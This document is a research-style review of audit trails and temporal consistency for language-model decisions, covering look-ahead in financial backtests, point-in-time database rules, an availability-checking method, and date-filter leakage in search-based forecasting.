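# Audit trails for language-model decisions when data access and licensing are restricted

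## What an audit trail records, and what restricts it

An audit trail is a chronological record, protected against undetected changes, that lets an outsider reconstruct what a system did and who authorised it. In bookkeeping, for example, an auditor can trace an entry in the accounts back to its invoice. Decisions made by large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to generate written replies, now need a similar record. Companies connect these models to document collections, databases and trading systems, and a reply can be an order to sell shares. Anyone who later disputes the order needs to know what information the model had at the time.

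The problem is sharpest in finance, because researchers and firms test trading systems on past data. In a backtest, the system makes decisions as if it were some day in the past, and the tester calculates what those decisions would have earned. The result is meaningful only if the system used no information that became available after that day. An outsider can check this only from a record, which often contains material that the tester is not allowed to store or share.

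### How a language-model system reaches a decision

A decision starts with a prompt, the text that the model receives. It contains standing instructions from the operator (the organisation that runs the system), a task and any accompanying material. On its own, the model can draw only on the prompt and on its weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training. Most working systems therefore add retrieval, in which software searches a collection for documents that match a query, often written by the model, and pastes passages from them into the prompt. In a tool call, the model writes a structured request, such as one for the latest price of a share, and ordinary software carries it out and adds the result, the tool output, to the prompt. A system that repeats this loop and acts on the results is an agent. The final output may be a sentence for a person or an instruction for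 another program.

An agent can also leave records of reads and writes to a memory, messages between agents, and claims the model made along the way, according to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works.

Some systems split a single decision among several models. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test environment in which an agent manages a million dollars in shares of large American companies, and each stage of a decision writes its own record. Six "analyst" models first score the candidate shares, each using one kind of information, such as news or company filings. Another model, the constructor, then proposes how to divide the money, and a fixed program trims the proposal until it fits the investor's risk limits.

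Cai and colleagues used those intermediate records to trace a difference in performance to the analysts, which they could not have done from the final orders alone. They saved the analysts' scores and fed the same scores to five different constructor models. When the scores came from gpt-5, four of the five did better than an equal split among the top-ranked candidates. When they came from DeepSeek-V3.2, none did with the full pool of 50 candidates. The experiment covers only one decision date and two months of returns, so it is weak evidence about which model to trade with.

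A smaller, invented example is enough for most purposes. In November 2026, an asset manager tests an agent on past data. In one step, set at 15:30 on 10 May 2024, the agent decides to sell a share. It has read a news article from a licensed archive, a database value for the company's first-quarter earnings, and a price returned by a tool. The agent's model runs on an outside provider's servers.

This one sale involves four times. The decision time is when a system makes its decision or, in a test on past data, the past moment that the test simulates, which here is 15:30 on 10 May 2024. The execution time is when the computation actually ran, two and a half years later. The earnings figure's reference time is the period it describes, the first quarter of 2024. The figure's availability time is when the system in question could first have read it.

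An event and the news of it can have different dates, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, and people easily confuse the two. Companies also revise their accounts later, and newspapers correct their articles. OpenPM deals with this by attaching an availability time to every record. For a quarterly report, this is the time at which the American filing system accepted it, not the last day of the quarter.

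A decision has temporal consistency if no information with an availability time after the decision time influenced it. A violation of temporal consistency is called look-ahead.

### Audit trails, debugging logs and model cards

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the most explicit definition of an audit trail for language models, as a "chronological, tamper-evident, context-rich ledger of lifecycle events and decisions". The ledger links technical facts (models, data, training runs, deployments) to governance decisions, such as an approval or a waiver that lets a team depart from a rule. An organisation can use it to reconstruct what changed, when, and who authorised the change. "Tamper-evident" is weaker than "tamper-proof", because someone may still be able to alter an entry, but the alteration will show. The usual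 way to detect alterations is with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from content, which changes if the content changes.

The debugging logs that developers already keep are not enough for an outside audit. They help the people who built the system find faults, and those people know the software, can often run it again, and lose little if old entries disappear. An outside auditor has none of these advantages and must also consider that the operator may have an interest in the result. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call but neither the query nor the data returned, so no one can reconstruct what the agent learned from the call.

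*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) argues that even when a tool makes every event visible, reviewers must still work out which actions, files and checks matter for a particular conclusion. Wang and colleagues also found that few of the systems they surveyed report protecting the audit trail against changes.

The other familiar document is the model card, a developer's published summary of a model's abilities, data, test results and limitations. Ojewale and colleagues describe such documents as static because they typically record a model's state at one release. The auditor of the invented sale might learn from a card what the model was built for, but not which article the agent read.

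Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with a hypothetical bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage. Months later, the bank's own underwriters find the mortgage unsuitable for the customer. Investigators want to know which model version, prompt template and settings the chatbot was using, and who had approved that configuration. This information is scattered across configuration files, developers' tracking tools and email threads. With an audit trail, the investigators could look up the versions and approvals in one place. They would still have to find out why the customer got bad advice, because the trail establishes only the order of events.

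That limit also matters for look-ahead. A log can show that a later document was in the prompt, but it can rarely show that the document changed the answer. A cautious auditor therefore treats everything the model received before it decided as a possible influence.

Nian and colleagues object that this kind of trail covers the life of a model (training, release, monitoring) rather than a single run of an agent, with its tool calls, retries and approvals. The objection is mostly right. Ojewale and colleagues' demonstration software does log requests to a running model, but mainly as hashes and response times, which are not enough to reconstruct a decision. The single run is the part that matters for look-ahead. A decision trace is the part of the audit trail that belongs to one decision: the prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls and outputs, model version, times and result.

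Nian and colleagues also distinguish three terms that people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system followed the rules and who was responsible if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to determine this. Auditing is reconstructing what happened from that evidence. Even a competent auditor can therefore fail because the system never produced the evidence they needed.

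When an auditor checks a record against a rule, there are three possible results: the system complied, the system broke the rule, or the record is not enough to decide. If a rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, the result is always the third, however many events the log holds. In the invented example, the agent may use nothing from after 15:30 on 10 May 2024. Without an availability time for the earnings figure, or other evidence that establishes it, an auditor cannot tell whether the sale complied with that rule.

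### The requirement for tests on past data

The clearest statement of what the record should contain for financial tests is in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by researchers from universities and the financial industry. They start from the principle that a system may use only information that existed and was accessible at the decision time, whether it comes from the model's weights, retrieval or a tool. If a source can change, they want the system to work from a snapshot, a frozen copy of the source as it stood at a recorded time.

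Then they turn to documentation. An evaluation should record:

- the prompts
- the retrieved documents, or identifiers for them
- the tool outputs
- the decision times.

Where licences or access limits make full logging infeasible, they ask that the study instead document its data sources, their versions, the limits on disclosure, and as-of metadata, which gives the date whose state of knowledge a source or query result reflects. Either way, an independent auditor should be able to "verify temporal consistency at the level of individual actions".

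The last few words make this demanding, because the auditor has to be able to pick out the sale at 15:30 and check the article, the earnings figure and the price one by one. A general assurance that a study used only data up to May 2024 would not be enough. Xu and colleagues want much the same records to judge whether a trading agent stayed within its information boundary. Their list consists of a history of timestamps, the tool responses, anything the agent wrote to memory, its trading signals and a trace of the execution.

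Kong and colleagues treat their requirements as pass or fail. A study that fails one can still serve as a stress test or a proof of concept, but it cannot support a claim that the system would make money in use.

Published work falls far short of this. Kong and colleagues reviewed 164 papers on language models in finance from the main programmes of leading conferences between 2023 and 2025. Only 26.8% of them, about 44 papers, acknowledge look-ahead, and a single sentence among the limitations is enough to count as acknowledgement.

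Zhang (2026), in *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs*, found that of 75 papers with a trading test, 30 do not discuss look-ahead, 24 acknowledge it but do not control for it, and 21 use some safeguard, most often a test period that begins after the model's training data ends. These counts warrant some caution because the papers come from one curated collection, language models did the coding, and the author sells research tools in this area. However, he fixed his method before coding and has released the codes with supporting quotations, so others can check them.

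A safeguard against what the model learned in training does not cover what the agent read during the test. Xu and colleagues examined 14 trading studies, and each gave only partial information on timing. They picked the studies by hand, so their results cannot be used to estimate a rate for the field. MarketSenseAI is typical of the sample. It updates company accounts as quarterly reports become available and trades on its month-end signals in the following month, which is careful. But it also uses descriptions of companies and sectors to choose which firms to compare, and the paper does not specify when those descriptions became available. This gap does not prove look-ahead, but a reader cannot rule it out.

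### What restricts the record

Some of these gaps are simple omissions, and others come from restricted content, which the operator may use but may not freely store, show or pass on. The restriction can have three origins.

A licence may allow an operator to read a news archive or a price feed but forbid it to keep or share copies. Privacy law or a duty of confidentiality may protect people or clients who appear in a prompt or a document. A model's provider may also keep the model's workings secret, including instructions the provider adds to every prompt and changes it makes to the model after training.

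Ojewale and colleagues name nearly the same three restrictions as reasons organisations will not share raw logs: contracts, privacy and trade secrets. The invented sale faces at least two of them, the licence on the news article and the outside provider's secrecy.

Money is a further obstacle. Kong and colleagues asked researchers and practitioners to name the biggest bottleneck in dealing with bias, and 50 completed the survey. Half named the lack of tools, 28% the difficulty of getting good point-in-time data, which shows what was known on a given date, and 8% the price of data. Critics could fairly say that strict requirements favour rich institutions over small research groups. Kong and colleagues reply that researchers who lack the data for a strong claim should make a weaker one.

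That seems right for people who never had the data, but it is less convincing for an operator that has the data and isn't allowed to show it. If the operator's test was sound, weakening the claim would discard a true result because outsiders cannot check it. Letting the claim stand, however, would mean taking the operator's word. The substitute that Kong and colleagues propose is meant for this situation, but they give it only one sentence, which doesn't explain how an auditor would get from a list of sources and versions to a finding about a particular sale.

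## Temporal consistency of a model's actions

To reach a finding about the sale at 15:30, an auditor needs a date for every input the agent used. Most records carry several dates, but only one shows whether the agent could have had the information.

### Four kinds of time

Suppose the test log shows that the agent read the earnings figure at 09:14 on 12 November 2026. If the clock and the log are reliable, that timestamp proves only the execution time. The tester set the decision time, and the reference time is part of the figure's description. Evidence for the availability time has to come from the source, for example an acceptance stamp from the filing system or a copy of the database from May 2024.

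The log is stronger evidence of temporal consistency in live use than in a test on past data. An agent that reads a figure and sells a share at 15:30 today can't have used tomorrow's news, because that news doesn't exist yet. In a test on past data run in November 2026, the agent can read anything published up to then, and the log entry looks the same whether the figure dates from May or August 2024.

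Financial databases add further dates. In *BuySideFlow*, Bo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that write database queries for investment research, and they warn that date columns are not interchangeable. A column may hold the end of the reporting period, the day of disclosure, the date a fact starts or stops being true, or the time someone inserted or last changed the row. In one case, a fund manager's appointment took effect on 23 December but became public on 25 December, so a decision on 24 December can't rely on it, although the manager was already in the job. Of the 16,541 appointments in the database that took effect between January 2024 and September 2025, 10,710 (65%) became public only after they took effect.

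Insertion times are imperfect evidence of when data became available. Of 20,462 fund valuations dated 29 March 2024, 1,367 first entered the database on or after 1 April. A system that reads only that database could not have used those valuations before they were inserted, whatever date they carry. But when a vendor loads ten years of history in one night, every record gets that night's insertion time, and a "last changed" time doesn't show when the information first appeared. Bo and colleagues use the insertion time only where a task requires or permits it.

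### The availability rule

*Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) pairs each data value with its availability time α. A decision at time t may use the value only if α ≤ t. The rule does not depend on the reference time, which is the time the value describes, so a decision made today cannot use a figure about last week that becomes known next week.

In the invented example, suppose the company published earnings of $1.20 a share for the quarter to 31 March on 2 May 2024, then restated them as $0.95 on 9 August. For the decision on 10 May, the $1.20 figure passes because it was published before that date, and the $0.95 figure fails because it was published after. A filter that admits any quarter that ended before 10 May would let both through, since they describe the same quarter. A database that keeps only the latest figure would return $0.95 for the 10 May decision.

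The difference can reverse a decision. A $96 share trades at 20 times annualised earnings (four times the quarter's figure) if quarterly earnings were $1.20 per share, and at about 25 times if they were $0.95. An agent told to sell anything above 22 times would keep the share if it used the first earnings figure and sell it if it used the second.

The price from the tool needs the same treatment. Suppose the asset manager's licence covers a feed with a 15-minute delay. The price from 15:20 then arrives at 15:35, five minutes too late, and the newest price the agent could have had at 15:30 is the one from 15:15. A competitor with a live feed could have used the 15:20 price. Availability depends on the licence as well as the data, and in a backtest the relevant licence is that of the system being simulated. This is easy to miss because an archive of past prices usually lists each price under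 the time of the trade and doesn't show the delay.

| Input | Reference time | Availability time | Decision at 15:30 on 10 May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings as first published, $1.20 | Quarter to 31 March 2024 | 2 May 2024 | Passes |
| Earnings as restated, $0.95 | Quarter to 31 March 2024 | 9 August 2024 | Fails |
| Share price, delayed feed | 15:20 on 10 May 2024 | 15:35 on 10 May 2024 | Fails |
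| Share price, live feed | 15:20 on 10 May 2024 | 15:20 on 10 May 2024 | Passes |

Someone still has to decide when each kind of source counts as available. For OpenPM, Cai and colleagues treated a summary of five minutes of trading as available when the five minutes end, an economic statistic on the date of the release that contained it, and a news article 30 minutes after publication. The 30-minute delay is a convention that affects which articles the model can use for a decision. An article published at 15:10 would become available at 15:40, too late for a sale at 15:30. An auditor can dispute such a convention only if the operator has recorded it.

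### How often agents break the rule

OpenPM applies the rule before the agent sees anything, whereas Bo and colleagues required the agents to apply it themselves. They built 408 Chinese-language tasks from questions that two researchers at a securities firm had collected, such as which shares in a sector had accelerating revenue on a given date. The agents answered by writing programs in SQL, sometimes together with Python, to query a fixed sample of a licensed financial database with 110 tables, which holds records from before and after the dates in question. In 311 of the tasks, a correct program has to enforce a disclosure cutoff.

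Bo and colleagues call a program point-in-time valid if it meets three conditions at every decision date. Every input that affects the decision must have been available by the cutoff. Facts such as a company's listing status or industry must be the ones that applied at the date the task specifies. Where several versions of a record exist, the program must pick the one the task requires from those available in time. Their auditors looked for three kinds of violation:

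- **Confused times.** The program mixes up the time at which a fact holds, the time at which it became public and the time at which the database recorded it. For example, it uses an annual report for a decision in December because the financial year ends in December, although the company published the report the following March.
- **Current state in place of history.** The program builds a list of shares for a past date from today's listings, and so drops companies that have since left the market.
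- **Faulty reconstruction.** The program uses the right historical source but handles it wrongly. It might check when an industry classification began but not whether it had already expired.

Nine combinations of model and agent software produced correct results on only 16.2% to 36.8% of the tasks. The audit of 900 runs on 100 of the tasks found at least one violation in 193 of the 380 runs with correct results (50.8%) and in 345 of the 520 runs with wrong results (66.3%). Confused times were the most common kind of violation, appearing in 449 of the 538 runs with violations.

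The fund manager's appointment comes from one of these runs, in which the task asked for funds under a certain manager as of 24 December 2025. The agent's queries had shown that the appointment started on 23 December and was disclosed on 25 December. Its final program checked only the start date and included the fund, even though the prompt contained the information needed to apply the rule.

Explicit instructions help only somewhat. An agent running GPT-5.5 committed violations in 54% of the 100 tasks when its prompts included guidance on point-in-time rules, and in 66% when they did not. The two sets of prompts also differed in other ways, so the guidance may not account for the whole gap.

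A language model proposed the audit's labels, and experts checked the evidence and made the final decisions. A data scientist who had not seen the labels then examined 200 of the runs and agreed with the audit on whether a violation was present in 91% of them. The data scientist found violations in 105 runs and the audit found them in 119, so the audit may be a little strict. The share of correct runs with violations stays between 49.5% and 52.1% regardless of how two disputed conditions about listings are treated.

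The 50.8% includes violations that involve no look-ahead. A program that picks an expired industry classification, for example, uses outdated information rather than information from the future. A program may also omit a date check without harm because the data happen to contain no late record. Bo and colleagues tested whether the violations could affect the answers. From the 193 correct runs with violations, they executed 135 of the programs on databases with invented but plausible changes, such as a later disclosure date, and compared the answers with those of a reference program on the same altered data. In 113 cases the program crashed or its answer differed by more than rounding. They chose the changes to provoke errors, so 113 out of 193 does not measure how often the violations matter in practice, but it does show that many of the answers were correct only because the original data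 happened not to expose the error.

A correct result is therefore poor evidence of temporal consistency, and a quick scan of the code isn't enough either. Bo and colleagues wrote an automatic screen that searches programs for missing date checks and similar patterns. Of the 200 programs it flagged, 188 had a violation, but it found only 35% of all violating programs and 25% of those that gave correct results.

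### The two-run definition

A definition based on altering the data and watching the output is stronger than the availability rule, which checks the date on each input. Later information can be contained in an input with an early date. Suppose the prompt contains the sentence "this share is among the most expensive fifth of its sector", filed under 10 May 2024. If someone calculated that ranking in 2026 from restated accounts, the sentence passes the date check but still brings the August figure into the decision.

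Fonseca's definition closes this gap. Take two complete sets of data, I and I′, that agree on everything with an availability time up to t and may differ in any way after that. Run the same pipeline (the whole chain of steps from data to decision) on both. The pipeline is free of look-ahead if the decision at t is always the same:

if I and I′ agree up to t, then decision(I, t) = decision(I′, t), for every t and every such pair.

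Kong and colleagues call the same requirement non-anticipativity. Fonseca adapted his version from computer security, where "non-interference" means that secret information cannot alter what the public sees. His version replaces secret information with future information.

In the example, I is the real history, in which the company restates its earnings as $0.95. In I′, it restates them in August as $1.30 instead. A pipeline that reads the latest figure computes a ratio of about 25 in the first run and 18 in the second, so an agent with a limit of 22 sells in the first and holds in the second. The two histories differ only in data that did not exist on 10 May, so the pipeline has look-ahead. A pipeline that reads the original $1.20 computes a ratio of 20 in both runs.

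The definition covers every possible change to the future, and no tester can try them all. A tester who finds one pair of runs with different decisions has proved look-ahead, but equal decisions in a thousand pairs prove only that those thousand changes had no effect.

A further difficulty is that language models don't always give the same output for the same input. Some do not reproduce their answers exactly even at "temperature zero", the setting that should remove random choice, which is why Cai and colleagues repeated their analysts' work three times. A changed decision might therefore be noise, so a tester would have to run each version many times and compare how often the agent sells. This gives a statistical answer, but the definition requires an exact one.

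### Checking a pipeline without running it

Testing a pipeline against possible futures can never be exhaustive, so Fonseca proposes inspecting the pipeline itself. His paper, a single-author preprint from July 2026, defines a small language for data pipelines. The language covers the steps that financial tests usually need, including moving averages, joins of several sources, document searches, and "as of" reads, which retrieve what a data store held on a given date. A checker follows each value through the pipeline and computes its "effect", Fonseca's term for the latest availability time of anything that could have influenced the value.

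The effect of raw data is the time it becomes available, and the effect of a calculation is the latest effect among its inputs. In the example, the 15:15 price from the delayed feed has an effect of 15:30 on 10 May, and the $1.20 has an effect of 2 May. Their ratio therefore has an effect of 15:30 on 10 May, and the checker accepts it for the decision at 15:30. If the pipeline uses $0.95 instead, the ratio's effect is 9 August and the checker rejects it.

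Suppose a script labels the $0.95 with the date of the original report, 2 May. This can happen by accident when someone joins a table of current figures to a table of filing dates. A check of the labels alone would accept the figure. Fonseca's checker tracks the label and the effect separately. Relabelling changes the label to 2 May but leaves the effect at 9 August, because the value still depends on the company's August announcement.

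An "as of" read can legitimately produce an earlier effect because it changes which value the pipeline gets. A request for the earnings as of 10 May should return $1.20, and the later figure never enters the pipeline. The checker therefore uses the date in the request as the result's effect.

#### Why no checker can handle every pipeline

The method fails if a pipeline may compute availability times from the data itself, with a rule such as "if this value is above a threshold, treat the item as available two days ago". Fonseca argues that no checker can give the right answer for every pipeline in a language that allows such rules. He bases this on the halting problem, the classic result that no program can tell, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop.

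No checker can correctly determine whether every pipeline has look-ahead, because such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program P, a pipeline can run one more step of P each day and also contain the next day's price. It labels that price as available today if P has stopped, and as available tomorrow if P is still running. A decision therefore receives the next day's price early if and only if P eventually stops, so checking this pipeline for look-ahead would determine whether P halts.

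The argument works only if the pipeline withholds any value whose label lies in the future. Fonseca's printed rule for decisions passes values on regardless of their labels, so the pipeline has look-ahead even if P never stops. The printed proof therefore has a gap, though adding an explicit condition that blocks such values seems to repair it.

#### What a checker can do in linear time

Fonseca avoids the problem by forbidding such rules. In the restricted language, an availability time may depend on the decision time, fixed dates, other items' availability times and constant delays, and on the earliest or latest of a fixed number of these. It may never depend on a value. He argues that real sources fit this pattern, because filing dates and market closing times do not depend on the numbers a pipeline processes. The delayed price feed also fits, since its availability time is the time of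 the trade plus 15 minutes.

Under this restriction, the checker goes through the pipeline once, and its running time grows in proportion to the number of steps. Fonseca timed it on pipelines of 10 to 100,000 steps and found a growth exponent of 1.023, where 1 would be exactly proportional. The exponent had been 1.39 before he replaced an inefficient piece of code. Running time grows faster than proportionally for long nests of "earliest of" and "latest of" conditions. The check took about half a millisecond with 32 nested terms and about a tenth of a second with 128.

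The linear-time result applies to the checker's verdict, which doesn't always match whether the pipeline has look-ahead. Fonseca proves that, under certain assumptions, every pipeline the checker accepts is free of look-ahead, but the checker also rejects some pipelines that have no look-ahead.

An agent that chooses how many searches to run has no fixed number of steps, so it fits the restricted language poorly. Once the agent has finished, its decision trace is a finite list, and an auditor can apply the same arithmetic to check that the latest effect among everything the model received is no later than the decision time. This check covers only one sale, whereas Fonseca's theorem covers every decision a pipeline could make.

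### The test with planted leaks

Fonseca compared his checker with two kinds of detector that run the pipeline. A two-run detector alters future data at a sample of dates and checks whether any decision changes. A tiling detector cuts the data into shifted windows and looks for results that disagree. He wrote 53 test pipelines, 33 with planted look-ahead ("leaks") and 20 without.

| Tool | Leaks missed, of 33 | False alarms, of 20 clean pipelines |
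|---|---|---|
| Checker | 0 | 15 |
| Two-run detector | 18 | 0 |
| Tiling detector | 33 | 0 |

The detectors missed three groups of leaks. The first affected only dates between the sampled ones. In the second, the future value was compared with a threshold, and the alteration didn't move the value across it. For example, if the pipeline checks only whether tomorrow's price is above $100, changing the price from $105 to $110 makes no difference. The third group contained relabelled data.

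The checker raised 15 false alarms because it checks which values enter a calculation but not what the calculation does with them. Some of the clean pipelines it rejected subtracted a future value from itself, leaving zero, and the others passed it to an operation that ignored it. The checker accepted the remaining five clean pipelines, which could be judged by dates alone. Fonseca shows that any checker that doesn't examine what calculations do must make these mistakes if it is never to accept a pipeline with look-ahead.

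That strictness is less of a drawback for language models than it would seem from the figure of 15 out of 20. Most auditors can't see inside a model, so they already have to treat everything it received as a possible influence.

Fonseca designed the cases to defeat the detectors, so the miss rates are a poor guide to everyday practice. The cases do show that such leaks exist and that a detector can miss them. The checker missed none of the 33 cases, but with so few cases, its true miss rate on cases of this kind could be as high as 9.1%, by Fonseca's calculation.

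Fonseca also tried the checker on pipelines built from real market data. It accepted all four clean versions, and a separate two-run test found nothing wrong with them. It rejected all five versions with look-ahead, including one based on weekly releases, for which the two-run test had found no changed decision. Outsiders can't repeat this part because Fonseca's licences forbid him to share the data. He describes a public package of synthetic data that reproduces the pattern of the results but not the exact figures.

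### What the check takes on trust

Fonseca's guarantee holds for pipelines written in his small language. To use it on an ordinary Python backtest, someone has to translate the backtest faithfully. Beyond that, it rests on three assumptions:

1. The dates from the source are right.
2. A read "as of" a date returns only what existed on that date.
3. Each operation uses nothing except the inputs the pipeline gives it.

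The checker cannot detect a failure of the first assumption. It can detect a script relabeling the $0.95 because it has already recorded the August date, but if the vendor itself delivers the $0.95 with the date 2 May, the checker has no August date to compare against. Fonseca explicitly leaves wrong source dates out of scope, and an auditor has to check them by other means.

All three assumptions are reasonable for share prices from a careful vendor. The second is doubtful for documents, because a publisher can edit an article without changing its date, and a request for the text as of 10 May then returns later wording. The third is doubtful for language models, because a model trained in 2025 may have memorized the restatement from its training data, which can then affect the decision without appearing in any input. Fonseca acknowledges that his method can't inspect a model's weights.

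Cai and colleagues address this uncertainty by giving each OpenPM run a certificate marked "pass", "fail" or "unknown". All five models in their comparison passed. The researchers claim only that the certificate reduces and limits the risk of look-ahead for the routes they test. It would be hard to claim much more for any system that contains a language model.

An agent's memory may also fail the second assumption, even when every document and database is a perfect snapshot. *A Historical Corpus Is Not a Historical System* (2026) defines a historically valid state as the collection frozen at time t, the search software's settings and index from that time, and a memory built only from earlier interactions. Suppose the asset manager runs the whole of 2024 twice and keeps the agent's notes from the first pass. When the second pass reaches 10 May, the memory already contains a note from the simulated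 9 August that the company has restated its earnings. The agent may have written that note an hour earlier in real time, but the note's decision time is 9 August 2024. An auditor can detect this only if each note records both its decision time and its execution time.

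## Evidence that retrieved documents and tool outputs are not from later

An availability check is only as reliable as the dates it uses. The usual evidence for an article or web page is its publication date, which shows when the page first appeared. But the publisher may have edited the page since then, and the auditor needs to know what it contained when the decision was made.

### Why a date filter lets later information through

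A search index can show an old date for a page that is updated every day. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the example of Yahoo Finance's pages of past share prices, whose tables grow with each trading day. In one test, an agent had to predict the closing value of Japan's Nikkei 225 share index on 23 January 2026 as if that day had not yet happened. With unrestricted web access, it gave the exact value, 53,846.87, in all three runs. In the run that the researchers traced, the value was in the excerpt under the first search result, so the agent never opened the page.

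Many other pages have no date. Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, collected 131,000 results from four commercial search services, and only 36.8% had a date. Of the dated results, 6.7% were dated after they were retrieved. These were typically previews of sports matches, which the site had given the date of the match and would later overwrite with the outcome. A date filter therefore discards many pages that a forecaster could have read at the time, and still lets in pages that have changed since.

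*Multiple Presents* (2009) describes this problem in searches for "frankenfood". Use of the word peaked between 1998 and 2000, but Google and AltaVista returned mostly pages from the latest year because sites kept updating them. Researchers still rely on date filters. The forecasting system in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) restricts its searches by both publication date and date of last update, but the second restriction helps only if the search service has recorded the update.

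### The audit of Google and DuckDuckGo

In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured how often search-engine date filters fail. They took 393 questions with known answers from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries for each question, and they ran these with the date filter set to the day the question opened. With each search engine, they fetched roughly 100 pages per question: 38,879 through Google and 34,454 through DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

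Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, then checked each page for information from after the cutoff and scored the page from 0 to 4. A score of 0 means the page had no later information, or none that was relevant. The table shows the share of questions with at least one page at or above each score.

| Score | What the later information offers | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Same topic, but no help with the answer | 98.5% | 98.2% |
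| 2 | A weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | A major clue, or the answer to part of the question | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | The answer itself | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all pages contained some later information. The percentages per question are much higher because one such page among a hundred is enough to count the question, so an agent that opens only five pages would run into fewer leaks. Leaks were more common for older cutoffs because publishers had had more time to change the pages. On Google, 46% of pages contained later information for cutoffs in 2021 and 2022, compared with 27% for 2025. The earliest years of a long backtest are therefore likely to be the least reliable.

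El Lahib and colleagues identified four ways later information gets past the filters. The most obvious is that someone updates the page. For a question opened in November 2021 on whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, Google returned a missile database first published in 2017. Its editors had since added launches up to 2023.

Material around an article can also leak later information. For the same question, Google returned a 2016 article with none in its main text, but a box of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.

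A page's own date can also be wrong. One page had a last-updated date of 2020 but contained information that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. This information answered a question about whether another country would join before 2024.

Omissions that reveal an outcome are harder to spot. For a question on whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the filter let through a CNN timeline of the conflict from 1951 to 2025. The timeline mentioned no war, so a reader could infer that there had been none. The researchers capped the score for such omissions at 3.

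#### What the leaks did to the forecasts

To measure the effect, the team asked gpt-oss-120b to forecast 93 yes-or-no questions from 2025 that opened after its training data ended. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25.

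With clean pages (score 0), the model's Brier score was 0.242, almost the same as its 0.244 with no pages. With pages that scored 3 or 4, its Brier score was 0.108. That is equivalent to giving the correct outcome a probability of 67% on every question, up from 51% with clean pages.

This gap does not estimate how much leaks inflate results on an average test, because all 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer. The model also received about 74 clean pages per question but only about five leaking ones, so some of the improvement may come from the leaking set being shorter and more relevant.

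The scoring looks fairly reliable. Two people labelled 134 pages between them, and the model gave the same score for 76.1% of the pages if scores 0 and 1 count as the same. Most disagreements were between neighbouring scores, and the weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large differences more heavily, was 0.85 out of 1. For pages that reveal the answer, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was 0.82 out of 1. However, the researchers also used these labelled pages to check their instructions during development, so the agreement may look slightly better than it would on new pages.

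The study has other limits. The same model judged the pages and made the forecasts, so it may have misread a page in the same way both times. It was given only selected passages of long pages, so it could have missed some leaks. The audit covers two search engines and one source of questions, and it doesn't test any remedies.

Tao and colleagues found the same problem with a different judge and different search services. They repeated their searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known. Even with date filters, the results all but stated the outcome for 43%, 60% and 92% of the questions, depending on the service. Their judge also flagged 10% of the questions when it examined results saved before the outcome, but most of these flags were false alarms or reflected facts that were already public.

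### Filters that read the page

A stricter filter checks the text as well as the date. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a date filter followed by a language model that looks for later information in the remaining pages. Chai and colleagues put a similar filter between their agents and the web, and the scores of five models fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100. Some of that drop may come from blocking legitimate evidence, since in a check of 150 page visits the filter blocked 14 harmless pages along with all 41 leaking ones.

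A filter that had been given the correct answer blocked *Variety*'s forecast of the Oscar nominations because it pointed to that answer, even though the article was published before the announcement. To avoid this, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, gave their filter neither the question nor the answer. It withheld 16.0% of 302,561 pages. When they repeated the review of 3,087 pages with more computation, they found only 14 pages that had passed but disclosed later information.

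*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) explains that even a perfect filter for later text would leave a distortion. Suppose an article misled its readers in May and its publisher corrected it in June. The filter removes the corrected article, so the agent never sees the misleading version that it would have had to deal with in May. Only a copy saved before the correction can restore that version.

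### Old pages selected with later knowledge

A saved copy of a page doesn't show that the agent would have found the page at the time. Paleka and colleagues searched Google for "jan 6" with results restricted to before 2020. One of the top results was an article on the Electoral College, a connection that makes sense only after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. A search for "wuhan" restricted to before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous during the pandemic. They present these cases as strong hints rather than proof, because nobody can run the 2018 search engine for comparison.

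The same thing could happen in the invented sale even if the news archive had a perfect snapshot from 10 May 2024. Suppose the snapshot contains a short, little-read item about an accountant who doubts the company's revenue figures. After the company restates its earnings in August, other journalists link to the item, and in 2026 a search engine ranks it first. The agent reads it and sells the share.

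Every word the agent read was available in May, so the fault appears only under the two-run definition and not under the availability rule. Without the restatement, nobody would have linked to the item, it would have stayed far down the list, and the agent would have kept the share.

A snapshot searched with a present-day ranking therefore fixes what the pages contain but not which pages the agent sees. In Bench to the Future, a set of forecasting questions with saved web pages, Google ranks the results as it would today, and software then drops any page that is not in the saved collection. The benchmark's developers acknowledge that the order may reflect later events.

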